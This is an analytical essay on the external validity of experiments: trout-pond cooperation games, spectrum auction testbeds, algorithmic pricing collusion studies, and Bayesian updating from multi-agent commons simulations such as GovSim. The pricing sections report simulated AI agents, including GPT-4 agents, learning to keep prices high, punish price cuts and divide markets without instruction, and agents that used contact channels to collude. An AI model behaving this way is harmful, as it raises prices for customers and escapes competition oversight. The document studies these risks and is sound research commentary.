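The closest human counterpart to GovSim was an experiment at a commercial trout pond in the Netherlands. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, put recreational fishermen into anonymous groups of four for six periods of 40 minutes. Each man could catch up to two trout per period and take them home. For every fish he left below that limit, each of the other three members of his group received €2. If nobody caught anything all morning, each man would earn €72. In a survey, 18 of the 20 regular customers who named a price valued the right to catch a first fish at less than the €6 it would cost the group, so most groups stood to gain by catching fewer fish.

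The men did not fish less when they received payments for leaving fish. Because catches depend on the weather and the season, Stoop and colleagues also counted how often the men cast their rods, and compared them with groups that received no such payments. The men cast 0.63 times a minute with the payments and 0.59 times without them, and they caught at least as many fish. Without this comparison, the June results would have looked like near-perfect cooperation, because trout bite poorly that month and the groups with payments earned an average of €62.71 per person out of a possible €72.

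The researchers then looked for the cause by running the game with virtual fish. Participants wrote down how many fish they wanted to catch. Each fish they caught earned them €1, and each fish they left earned each of the other three group members €0.50. Over six periods, a participant would earn €12 in a wholly selfish group and €18 in a fully cooperative one, so average earnings show how much of the possible catch people left.

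| Setting | Participants | Kind of fish | Share of the possible catch left |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 32 students | Virtual | About 16% |
| Restaurant at the pond, arranged as a laboratory | 32 fishermen | Virtual | About 28% |
| Beside the pond, while fishing | 28 fishermen | Virtual | About 38% |
| The pond | 44 fishermen | Real | No sign of restraint compared with groups that were not paid |

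Fishermen cooperated more than students, and more beside the water than at a desk, so neither the people nor the place can explain why cooperation vanished. Stoop and colleagues conclude that the activity made the difference. A man who has come to fish finds it harder to put down his rod than to write down a smaller number.

Perhaps fishing is too much fun to give up for money. To test this, the researchers designed another game in which restraint led to more fishing. Each group of four started with a shared quota of eight fish and had up to four hours. Any quota left at the end of an hour grew before the next one. It grew most when four fish were left, which brought it back to eight. A patient group could catch four fish an hour for three hours and eight in the last, 20 in total. A group that used up its quota in the first hour had to leave the pond.

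Six of the eight groups still had some quota at the end, a survival rate of 75% by GovSim's measure, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4o. But *Cooperation in a Dynamic Fishing Game* (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop, 2015) reports that the men fished as hard in earlier periods as in the last one, when they no longer had a reason to hold back, so they were not conserving anything. The quota lasted because trout are difficult to catch, whereas GovSim's agents can empty the lake by asking for 100 tons. A survival rate thus depends on how quickly players can take the resource as well as how much they want to take, and an experiment has to measure the two separately.

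A difference between rules found in the laboratory may also not appear outside it. In laboratory games, letting players punish or reward one another usually raises cooperation. *Punishment, Reward, and Cooperation in a Framed Field Experiment* (Noussair, van Soest and Stoop, 2011) gave participants these powers in a field setting. They used them sensibly, mostly punishing people who did not cooperate, but cooperation did not rise. So if sanctions preserve a shared resource in a simulation with AI agents, researchers should not assume that sanctions will help at all outside the simulation.

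### Predicting who will cooperate

Other field studies are more encouraging, partly because they address an easier question. The trout pond study tested whether people cooperated as much at the pond as in the laboratory. *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, by Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), tested whether a game could distinguish more cooperative people from less cooperative ones. The participants were Brazilian fishers who lived mainly off open fishing grounds. Those who were more cooperative and more patient in the laboratory exploited the grounds less in their daily work.

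In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) similarly compared 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They used a game to find conditional cooperators, meaning people who contribute if others do. Groups with more of them had healthier forests, and their members spent more time on patrol. Good management could also produce conditional cooperators, because belonging to a well-run group may teach people to expect cooperation. If so, the game could still predict which groups have healthier forests, but it would be a poor guide to which groups could be improved.

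These results do not contradict the trout pond. Suppose that everyone takes twice as much from a real fishery as from a simulated one. The game would understate the real catch by half, but the player who took the most in the game would still take the most from the fishery. Similarly, a commons game might show which language model is most likely to overuse a shared server, but not how often it would do so.

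Even rankings have a mediocre record overall. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, brought the same people to a laboratory in London three times in one week. On the second day, the participants played seven standard games, most with £10 at stake, including dictator games and a four-player game about contributing to a common fund. On the third day, as they left, they faced one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. The games did not significantly predict what people did in those situations.

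In a review of earlier studies, the same paper found that 39.7% of the published correlations between games and field behaviour were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). A typical game therefore accounts for about 2% (0.14 squared) of the differences between people in field behaviour. Chance alone would make about 5% of correlations significant, so some games probably predict some field behaviour. But Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez warn that journals prefer positive results, so the true average may be even lower.

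The forest study may have done better because the state of a forest reflects years of decisions by many people. A person who walks past a charity collector makes a single decision, which can depend on chance circumstances such as being late for a train. If so, a game between AI agents should be better at predicting a fleet's record over several months than its behaviour on a given afternoon.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez changed the dictator game step by step until it resembled a charity appeal, with a recipient in real need, money that the player had earned and a face-to-face request. With each step, the game became better at predicting how much participants gave to a collector they later met on campus. It did not become better at predicting whether they would open a link about volunteering, a situation the game did not resemble.

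Researchers need to decide which situation they want to predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, examined 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games and contained no field data. Of these, 34 linked the games to real settings, which ranged from tipping and tax to gossip and the choice of tattoos. With so many possible settings, a researcher can dismiss a failed prediction by saying the setting was wrong, and can explain a successful one afterwards. In AI risk reports, "shared resources" can likewise mean fish stocks, bandwidth or restaurant tables, so a field test of GovSim would be convincing only if the researchers named the resource in advance.

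### How laboratory tests helped to sell the airwaves

Experimental economists had one of their clearest practical successes when they helped to build a new market rather than predict an existing one. In 1993 the US Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction radio spectrum, which it had previously given away through hearings and lotteries. Designing the auction was difficult because licences are often worth more together. Suppose a company values two neighbouring licences at $100 million as a pair but only $20 million each on its own. If it pays $50 million for one and then fails to win the other, it loses $30 million.

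Economists working for the bidders, including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, proposed selling many licences at once over a series of rounds, keeping bidding open on all of them until nobody wanted to raise a bid. A company could then watch the total price of the set of licences it wanted and switch to another set if that one became too expensive. Theory supported the idea but could not show how the detailed rules would work together.

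Charles Plott and his colleagues at Caltech tried out such rules in small auctions with paid participants. Plott called this a testbed and wanted to learn whether the process did what its designers intended, and for the reasons they had given. The experimenters assigned each participant a value for every licence and paid winners the difference between that value and the price. They could therefore calculate whether the licences had gone to the people who valued them most, which nobody can do in a real auction because companies keep their valuations secret. The trials also helped find faults in the rules and software before real companies encountered them.

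The experiments were useful for comparing auction designs. In 1997 John Ledyard, David Porter and Antonio Rangel reported on more than 130 laboratory auctions and found that selling licences simultaneously worked better than selling them one after another. In deliberately difficult trials, allowing bids on packages of licences worked better still. The FCC nonetheless began its auctions without package bids.

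In July 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million, and a larger auction that ended in March 1995 raised about $7 billion. These sums are weak evidence that the rules were the best available, since nobody sold the same licences under different rules. But the auctions ran to completion and did broadly what the designers intended, which was the claim the laboratory tests could support.

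The philosopher Francesco Guala explains this success in a way that bears directly on AI. The experimenters got a mechanism to work in a laboratory version of the planned auction, and the FCC then reproduced the conditions it needed in the real one. They were not relying on a general law of bidding to hold in the telephone industry. The FCC decided who could bid, what bidders could see and by how much they had to raise a bid, and it ran the auction on its own software.

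The FCC's auctions ran into problems where it did not control the conditions. In a 1996 auction it let small companies pay in instalments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion and later filed for bankruptcy. A laboratory experiment in which students settle their accounts the same afternoon is unlikely to reveal that problem. In another auction, which closed in 1997, US West ended some of its bids with the digits 378, the number of a Minnesota market that it wanted a rival to leave. The FCC later limited bidders to a menu of set amounts, which made such messages much harder to send.

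### When the players are software

Language-model agents remove some of the obstacles that economists face. A tester can copy the deployed agent exactly, with its prompt, tools and spending limits, and run it a thousand times. The tester doesn't have to worry that only unusually helpful agents volunteered. The problem at the trout pond can also shrink, because an agent that requests computing time through software can do the same thing in a test that uses the same software. GovSim is closer to the virtual fish, since its agents only state how many tons they want.

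However, a company can test a copy of its own purchasing agent but not of the agents it will meet, because it does not know what prompts its competitors have written. Copying also helps people with bad intentions, since anyone who can rent the same model can search it for exploitable habits before negotiating with it. Levitt and List point out that businesses outside the laboratory design their offers to exploit other people's mistakes, as bookmakers do when they set odds. An experiment in which every agent follows the rules will not show the effects of such exploitation.

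Results about AI agents also go out of date much faster than results about people. Economists still learn from the bargaining games of the 1980s because people have changed little since then. In Affonso's tests, OpenAI's Mini models became far less cooperative over two upgrades. The sessions at the trout pond began in June 2008, and the paper appeared in 2012. An operator could replace its agents many times in that time, and a field study of one version would then describe software that nobody was still running.

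Validating the game instead of the model would be more durable. Researchers could test several older models in a game and check whether its ranking matched the models' records in use. If it did so repeatedly, there would be some reason to trust the game's results for a new model with no record yet. The average correlation of 0.14 in the human studies is a reason not to skip this check.

The method behind the spectrum auctions depends less on a long record, because the operator can run the test just before launch and repeat it after each upgrade. But it requires someone to be in charge. A firm that runs its own agents on its own servers can test them together, then keep the number of agents, the status reports and the limits on requests as they were in the test. Nobody has that control over agents from hundreds of firms that meet on the open internet, so a good laboratory result would offer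 much less assurance about them.

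## Pricing algorithms, where field data and law followed the simulations

Rival sellers' pricing programs also interact in markets that no single operator controls, but research on pricing has gone furthest beyond stylized games. In 2020, economists reported that two simulated learning programs had settled on high prices without being instructed to. Other researchers looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations, and California and New York have since passed laws on pricing software. Those laws deal mainly with competitors who pool data or make agreements, which the simulated programs did not do.

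### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two programs in charge of two competing firms that set prices at the same moment, period after period. The firms' products are similar but not identical. Firm 1 sells the quantity

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / (e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a is the products' quality (2 in the main experiment), and μ is how different the products seem to buyers (0.25). The 1 stands for buyers who purchase nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm picks the best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. At that price either firm could raise its profit for one period by about a fifth by dropping to 1.65 while its rival stayed put, so it is not obvious why high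 prices would last.

The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each has a table with a row for every pair of prices that the firms could have charged in the last period and a column for each of 15 prices it could charge now, 3,375 cells in all. A cell holds an estimate of the profit that will follow from that choice, with profits one period later counting for 5% less. After each period the program updates one cell:

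new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (this period's profit + 0.95 × best value available next period)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old. The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to whichever price has the highest value in the table. They have no information about demand and can communicate only through their prices.

To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

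Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%. In the combination they studied most closely it was 85%, so each firm earned about 44% more than it would have under competition. Δ fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

Programs that learn badly might charge high prices without colluding, because they never discover that a price cut is profitable. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program retaliated. If both had been charging 1.78, it cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that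 made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Calvano and colleagues also tested programs without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, and programs that give little weight to future profits, which the threat of punishment does little to deter. In both cases, prices fell close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that the original programs had learned to deter each other from cutting prices, at least in this market. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and say that more research is needed on whether it holds outside the simulation.

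### Would real firms' programs learn this?

At mid-range settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to learn. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need eight years to reach that number, and a petrol station with ten price changes a day would need more than 230. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that collusion on such timescales is irrelevant to the firm's goals. To a firm that values profit 5% less with each period of delay, a dollar that arrives after 100 periods is worth about half a cent today, so the firm would have little reason to choose a program for what might happen after 850,000.

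Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Their programs began to raise prices long before they had finished learning, and firms could train programs in simulation before using them. But a program trained against one partner has mostly learned how that partner behaves. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

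Faster methods have since narrowed the gap. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a more modern learning algorithm can reach a collusive outcome in a similar market within 50,000 periods. That is still a lot of periods for a petrol station, but it is about six months for software that reprices every five minutes. In 36% of simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where punishment did not protect the high prices, a firm could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by cutting.

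A different criticism is that the programs stop experimenting too soon. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices come from imperfect exploration, not from sophisticated algorithms. Calvano and his co-authors replied the same year by distinguishing genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments hold prices up, from spurious collusion, in which the programs merely miss a profitable price cut. Their original data give them some support, because when the programs explored more, they more often ended up with strategies that were best responses to each other, and profits did not fall.

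Yet *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude at all. The difference may come from when the programs explore. Calvano's programs experiment heavily at first and then stop, whereas a program that keeps trying random prices will disrupt any arrangement it has reached. Determining which is closer to commercial practice requires data from firms, and the same paper notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

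In the simulations, competitors commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, and start it at the same moment. They do so even though the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues considered outperforms it. The researchers argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to do all this. The researchers see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel or write collusion into the code.

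Studies with other designs show that the result does not depend on one set-up. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein found collusion between programs that take turns setting prices, provided they have few prices to choose from. With more options, prices tended to move in cycles that stayed above the competitive level. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports rewards and punishments among programs based on neural networks. These studies strengthen the claim that independent programs can learn to keep prices high, but they don't measure how many firms run programs that would do so.

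### Language models as price-setters

A language model needs no training period in the market, so the objection about time does not apply. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 agents into the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, the prompt gave an agent its unit cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents did not know the demand formula or that their competitor was also an AI agent.

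Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. One then repeated that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, either of which a shopkeeper could have written in good faith. The prompt that repeated the profit goal led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and profits were close to the monopoly level. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.69, and by Calvano's measure the agents captured about 55% of the possible gain from collusion. Agents with the other prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more,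 so the mention of undercutting did not work by giving the agents new information.

A prompt change meant to reduce collusion did not lower prices. Economic theory says that firms collude less if they care less about the future, so the researchers told some agents that earlier profits were always preferable to later ones. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, makes the model's reasoning focus on it more.

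To test whether fear of a price war influenced prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased some of the agent's other notes in both cases, but this cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effect is real but small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

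Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues use a broad one, which covers any learning algorithms that produce high prices without human design. Calvano and colleagues also require a punishment that makes price cuts unprofitable, and the evidence that GPT-4 agents punish this way is much weaker. With the higher-priced prompt, an agent lowered its next price by an average of only about 1 cent for every 10 cents that its rival had cut. If this held for larger cuts, an agent that cut its price from 1.90 to 1.65 and kept it there would eventually bring its rival down only to about 1.85, and would earn about 14% more than before. Agents may react more sharply to a large cut, but the experiment did not force one, as the experiment by Calvano and colleagues did.

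Tests in which the two firms used different prompts support the same conclusion. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm might therefore abandon the prompt that keeps prices highest once it noticed that its competitor was earning more. Customers would still pay more in the meantime, so the weaker evidence of punishment bears more on how long the high prices would last than on whether they do harm.

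The finding has held in one other model so far. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the higher-priced prompt with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the agents captured about 43% of the possible gain, well above the competitive level but below GPT-4's near-monopoly profits.

Other experiments have found different ways for language-model agents to avoid competing. In a 2024 study that *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate, firms had several products to sell, and their agents divided the products between them without communicating. *Institutional AI* also cites a 2026 simulation in which an online platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, gave agents ways to contact each other, and the agents used them to collude, according to Fish and colleagues.

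Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Whether the experiments apply to these tools depends on the models and prompts the tools use, and firms rarely publish either.

### Margins at German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database, so researchers could look for the effect in a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them adopted it.

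The database does not record which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from four signs. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, described these in a 2023 summary: how many times a day a station changes its price, how fast it responds to rivals, how it reacts to crude oil prices, and how it reacts to local weather. For each sign, the researchers found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other.

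About 20% of stations qualified. Every station has some week of sharpest change, so a few will have qualified by coincidence. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software in Germany, and this timing is the best indication that the method works.

An ambitious manager might also both buy software and raise margins for other reasons. The researchers therefore based their estimate on the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, which probably reflects a decision at headquarters rather than one station's circumstances. The estimate would be misleading if headquarters had changed its whole pricing policy at the same time. But a new policy should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, and those margins did not change significantly.

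That comparison is also the main reason to think that competition softened. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped a station with no competitors as much as any other. In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues add that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software. Stations in these markets became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers take this to mean that the programs learned that undercutting rivals would be unprofitable.

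The stations' software cannot have learned from scratch in the live market the way the simulated programs did. A station that changes its price ten times a day goes through fewer than 4,000 periods a year, and Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands. The software may have learned faster or trained on past data, as its developers describe. Alternatively, its suppliers may have adjusted it, or managers may have gradually noticed that price cuts no longer won them customers.

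*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses a model to show that simple programs which respond to rivals' prices can raise prices without collusion. If one seller's software matches any cut at once, its rival gains little by cutting. Among the online retailers in the study, the firms with the fastest pricing technology had the lowest prices. Retailers that could change prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest firm for the same products, and those that changed them weekly charged about 30% more. The model fits how quickly stations in Germany matched price cuts, but it fits less well with the finding of no change where only one of two stations had adopted a pricing algorithm.

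Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same product, the supplier's design or its access to both stations' data might also have kept prices up. Clark and Ershov could not observe which software each station used, and they recommend that authorities conduct a census to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm in the study.

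The estimated effect changed as the study developed. Hammond and colleagues' risk taxonomy gives increases of 9% on average and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. Both numbers match a September 2020 draft, but the 28% was out of date by that December, more than four years before the taxonomy appeared. Ershov gave another figure in a 2024 webinar for the Marketing Science Institute.

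| Version | Rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all local competitors adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Assad and colleagues, July 2020 | 12% | nearly 30% (two stations) |
| Assad and colleagues, September 2020 | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| Assad and colleagues, December 2020 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, June 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| Marketing Science Institute, July 2024 | not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

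The estimates changed partly because the method did. The December 2020 draft used three signs of adoption and counted about 30% of stations as adopters, while the 2023 summary used four signs and counted 20%. The published article's abstract gives no percentages and describes only the pattern, which barely changed between versions. A risk report that cites the study would do well to do the same. An impact assessment needs a number, though, and for small markets a range of 28% to 40% would be more honest than any single estimate.

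### What authorities and lawmakers relied on

Competition authorities were discussing the problem before Calvano and colleagues published their experiment. The OECD issued a report on algorithms and collusion in 2017, and the Canadian and British authorities published papers in 2018. By then, economists and lawyers had described how such collusion might work, and earlier simulations existed.

Official papers mostly treated the danger as a reason for monitoring. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, called for monitoring and more evidence. It suggested that if algorithms turned out to encourage collusion, firms that had broken competition law might have to prove that their software had not contributed. Britain's Digital Competition Expert Panel wrote in 2019 that a new legal approach might become necessary with "further evidence" of algorithms coordinating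 by themselves. That year, the French and German authorities concluded in a joint study that existing law was sufficient for the situations they had considered. This was a proportionate use of the simulations, which had shown that algorithms could collude but not how often they did.

Lawyers and legislators in the United States have been much readier to act on a different problem. Fisher (2025) points out that "algorithmic collusion" covers several ways pricing software can undermine competition. Programs can learn by themselves to avoid competing, but competitors can also use software to carry out an agreement, or give their private data to a common supplier that advises them all on prices.

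The cases against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, concern shared data and a common adviser. Tenants began suing in 2022, after the news organisation ProPublica investigated the software. The Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases and that its software used this to recommend rents to all of them. Their complaint drew on the companies' own documents and statements and on how the product worked. A court can weigh such evidence without deciding whether independent programs learn to collude.

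Some of RealPage's own publicity helped its opponents. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes an executive's answer to a question about the software's role in Nashville's 14.5% rent increase: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." The remark is poor evidence of how much the software raised rents, because a salesman has reason to exaggerate, but it is better evidence of what the company was offering landlords.

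In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in buildings that used them an average of $70 a month. It based the estimate on rental data and an economic model of landlords' pricing, not on a game between learning agents.

In the settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing, agreed that its software would stop using competitors' confidential information to recommend rents. The company may train its models on such information only if the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that had limited price cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

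A case about Las Vegas hotels shows how much it matters whether pricing software shares confidential data. Guests claimed that competing hotels had raised prices by using the same company's software. They did not show that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another, and a federal court dismissed the case in 2024. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025, holding that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same pricing software.

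California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The definition is broad, but the law only forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to set out facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops whose agents separately arrived at high prices, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, would not break this law unless there was also an agreement or coercion.

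New York's 2025 law goes further but applies only to housing. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information on rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, analysing it, and recommending rents or other terms. The ban can apply even if the data is not confidential and the landlords never speak to one another, so it covers some conduct that earlier antitrust law might have missed. But it still targets services that draw on several landlords' information, and neither Calvano's programs nor the GPT-4 agents had that feature.

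The simulations may have influenced these laws indirectly, by making it easier to believe that software could weaken competition. But both laws would make just as much sense if Q-learning programs never colluded, because a middleman who collects competitors' private data and advises them all on prices is a danger with or without an algorithm.

The remaining gap in the law is the case the experiments describe. If sellers run separate agents, look only at public prices and never make an agreement, most competition laws do not forbid the resulting high prices. The best evidence that this could happen still comes from simulations, apart from the German study, and its data do not show whether sellers used separate programs or shared a supplier. Meanwhile, prosecutors expect firms to understand their own software. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, warned companies that "'The model did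 it' is not compliance" in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues.

Calvano and colleagues suggested a more direct use for simulations. An authority that suspects collusion could demand a firm's pricing program and run it in a simulated copy of the firm's market. It could force a rival's price down for one period, as the researchers did, and see whether the program retaliates. This would test software that a firm actually uses, which the published experiments did not do. For a language-model agent, the authority would need the exact prompt as well as the model, because a sentence about undercutting was enough to change the prices GPT-4 chose.

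## How far one result should move a forecast

A competition authority that tests a firm's own pricing program in a copy of its market learns more about that firm than it could from a published game. The likelihood ratio expresses the difference as a number. It is the probability of the result if the feared problem is real, divided by its probability if the problem is not. Bayes' rule then gives the new forecast:

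odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a forecast of 20% means odds of 0.25.

### A game and a field pilot

The probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 20% probability that at least one in ten groups of deployed agents sharing a limited resource will exhaust it within a year. Then a team runs a commons game, and the agents exhaust the lake they share.

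The forecaster gives this result a probability of 0.9 if commons failures will be widespread and 0.6 if deployed agents will manage their resources properly. The second probability is still high because the game has no quotas or supervisors, so its agents might well empty the lake in either case. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the forecast from 20% to about 27%.

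A field pilot with real quotas and real work would separate the two possibilities much better.

| Result | Probability if failures will be common | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's resource collapses | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The game's resource survives | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| The pilot's resource collapses | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| The pilot's resource survives | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 5% |

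In the game, survival would have moved the forecast further than collapse did, because the forecaster expected a collapse either way.

People who accept the same experiment can still disagree about the 0.6 probability that well-behaved agents would empty the lake. A probability of 0.3 would give a ratio of 3 and a forecast of 43%. The GovSim results support 0.6 over 0.3. Adding one sentence to GPT-4o's prompt prevented the collapse, so a collapse under the original prompt is weak evidence about agents with other prompts.

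Reid and colleagues warn that extra supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems. Suppose supervisors stop three in four collapses before anyone records them. The probabilities of a recorded collapse drop from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.025, so a recorded collapse still has a likelihood ratio of 8. But a clean pilot now lowers the forecast from 20% to only 17%, rather than 5%. A firm that watches its pilot closely should therefore take failures seriously but lower its forecast only slightly if it sees none.

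Selective publication also weakens a result. If a team tries three independent games and publishes one that collapsed, the evidence is that at least one of the three collapsed. With the same probabilities for each game, the chance of that is 99.9% if failures will be common and 93.6% if not. The ratio falls to 1.07, and the forecast rises only to 21%.

### Repeats that are not independent

If the team plays its game five times with the same model and prompt, the runs should not count as five independent pieces of evidence. Suppose the lake collapses every time. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each run would raise the forecast to about 65%. But if that model and prompt always empty the lake, the last four runs add nothing to the first, and the forecast should stay at 27%.

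Repeating a run does help when the first collapse could have been a fluke. Suppose that some set-ups always collapse and the rest collapse half the time, and that the chance of having picked one that always collapses is 80% if failures will be common in deployment and 20% if not. The probability of one collapse is then 0.9 if failures will be common and 0.6 if not, as before. Five collapses in a row raise the forecast to 47%, because they make it likely that this set-up always collapses. More runs of the same set-up cannot raise the forecast above 50%. Raising it further would take results from a different model, prompt or game, or from a field test.

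A forecaster who reads about one experiment in two documents may count it twice. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy and the *International AI Safety Report* both use GovSim as evidence about shared resources. Applying the ratio of 1.5 once for each document would raise the forecast to 36% instead of 27%.

Dependence also shrinks the sample inside an experiment. Agents in one run share a history, so their behaviour tends to be alike. The within-run correlation, ρ, is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if they all behave identically. With N agents in groups of m, the number of independent agents that would carry the same information is

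N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty runs with five agents each give 100 agents. If the correlation between agents in the same run (ρ) is 0.8, they provide about as much information as 24 independent agents (100 / 4.2). For a behaviour that half the agents show, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points, twice what it would be if all 100 were independent.

Adding more agents to each run barely makes an estimate more precise. With a within-run correlation of 0.8, twenty runs of 50 agents (1,000 in total) would give about as much information as 25 independent agents, while forty runs of five would give about as much as 48, with a fifth as many agents. Mori and Johnson's finding that 48.1% of agents were "Opportunistic" came from 154 agents in 43 runs. If their within-run correlation were also 0.8, those agents would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the margin of error would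 grow from 8 percentage points to 14.

The same formula applies to runs that share a model. GovSim's 240 runs came from 16 models, and four of those models produced 24 of the 25 runs in which the resource survived. The correlation between runs on the same model, estimated by a standard analysis of variance, is about 0.33. For a claim about language models in general, the 240 runs therefore carry about as much information as 43 independent runs. The true number is probably lower, because several of the models were versions of Llama and likely resemble one another.

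### What a clean record rules out

If a group of agents fails with probability p in each run, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. After 60 runs without a failure, that rate is 4.9%, close to the approximation 3/n. An operator with 200 such groups could therefore still see about ten failures each time every group does one run's worth of work.

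| Clean independent runs | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

GPT-4o's perfect score in the GovSim fishery came from five runs, so its true failure rate there could have been as high as 45%. DeepSeek-V3's perfect score in the rerun by Curvo and colleagues came from only three runs. Counting agents instead of runs makes such records look better than they are. If the five agents in each run succeed or fail together, twelve successful runs provide 12 independent results rather than 60, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

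These limits apply only to the conditions tested. For example, sixty runs without a failure with a steady supply of fish give no limit on the failure rate in a drought.

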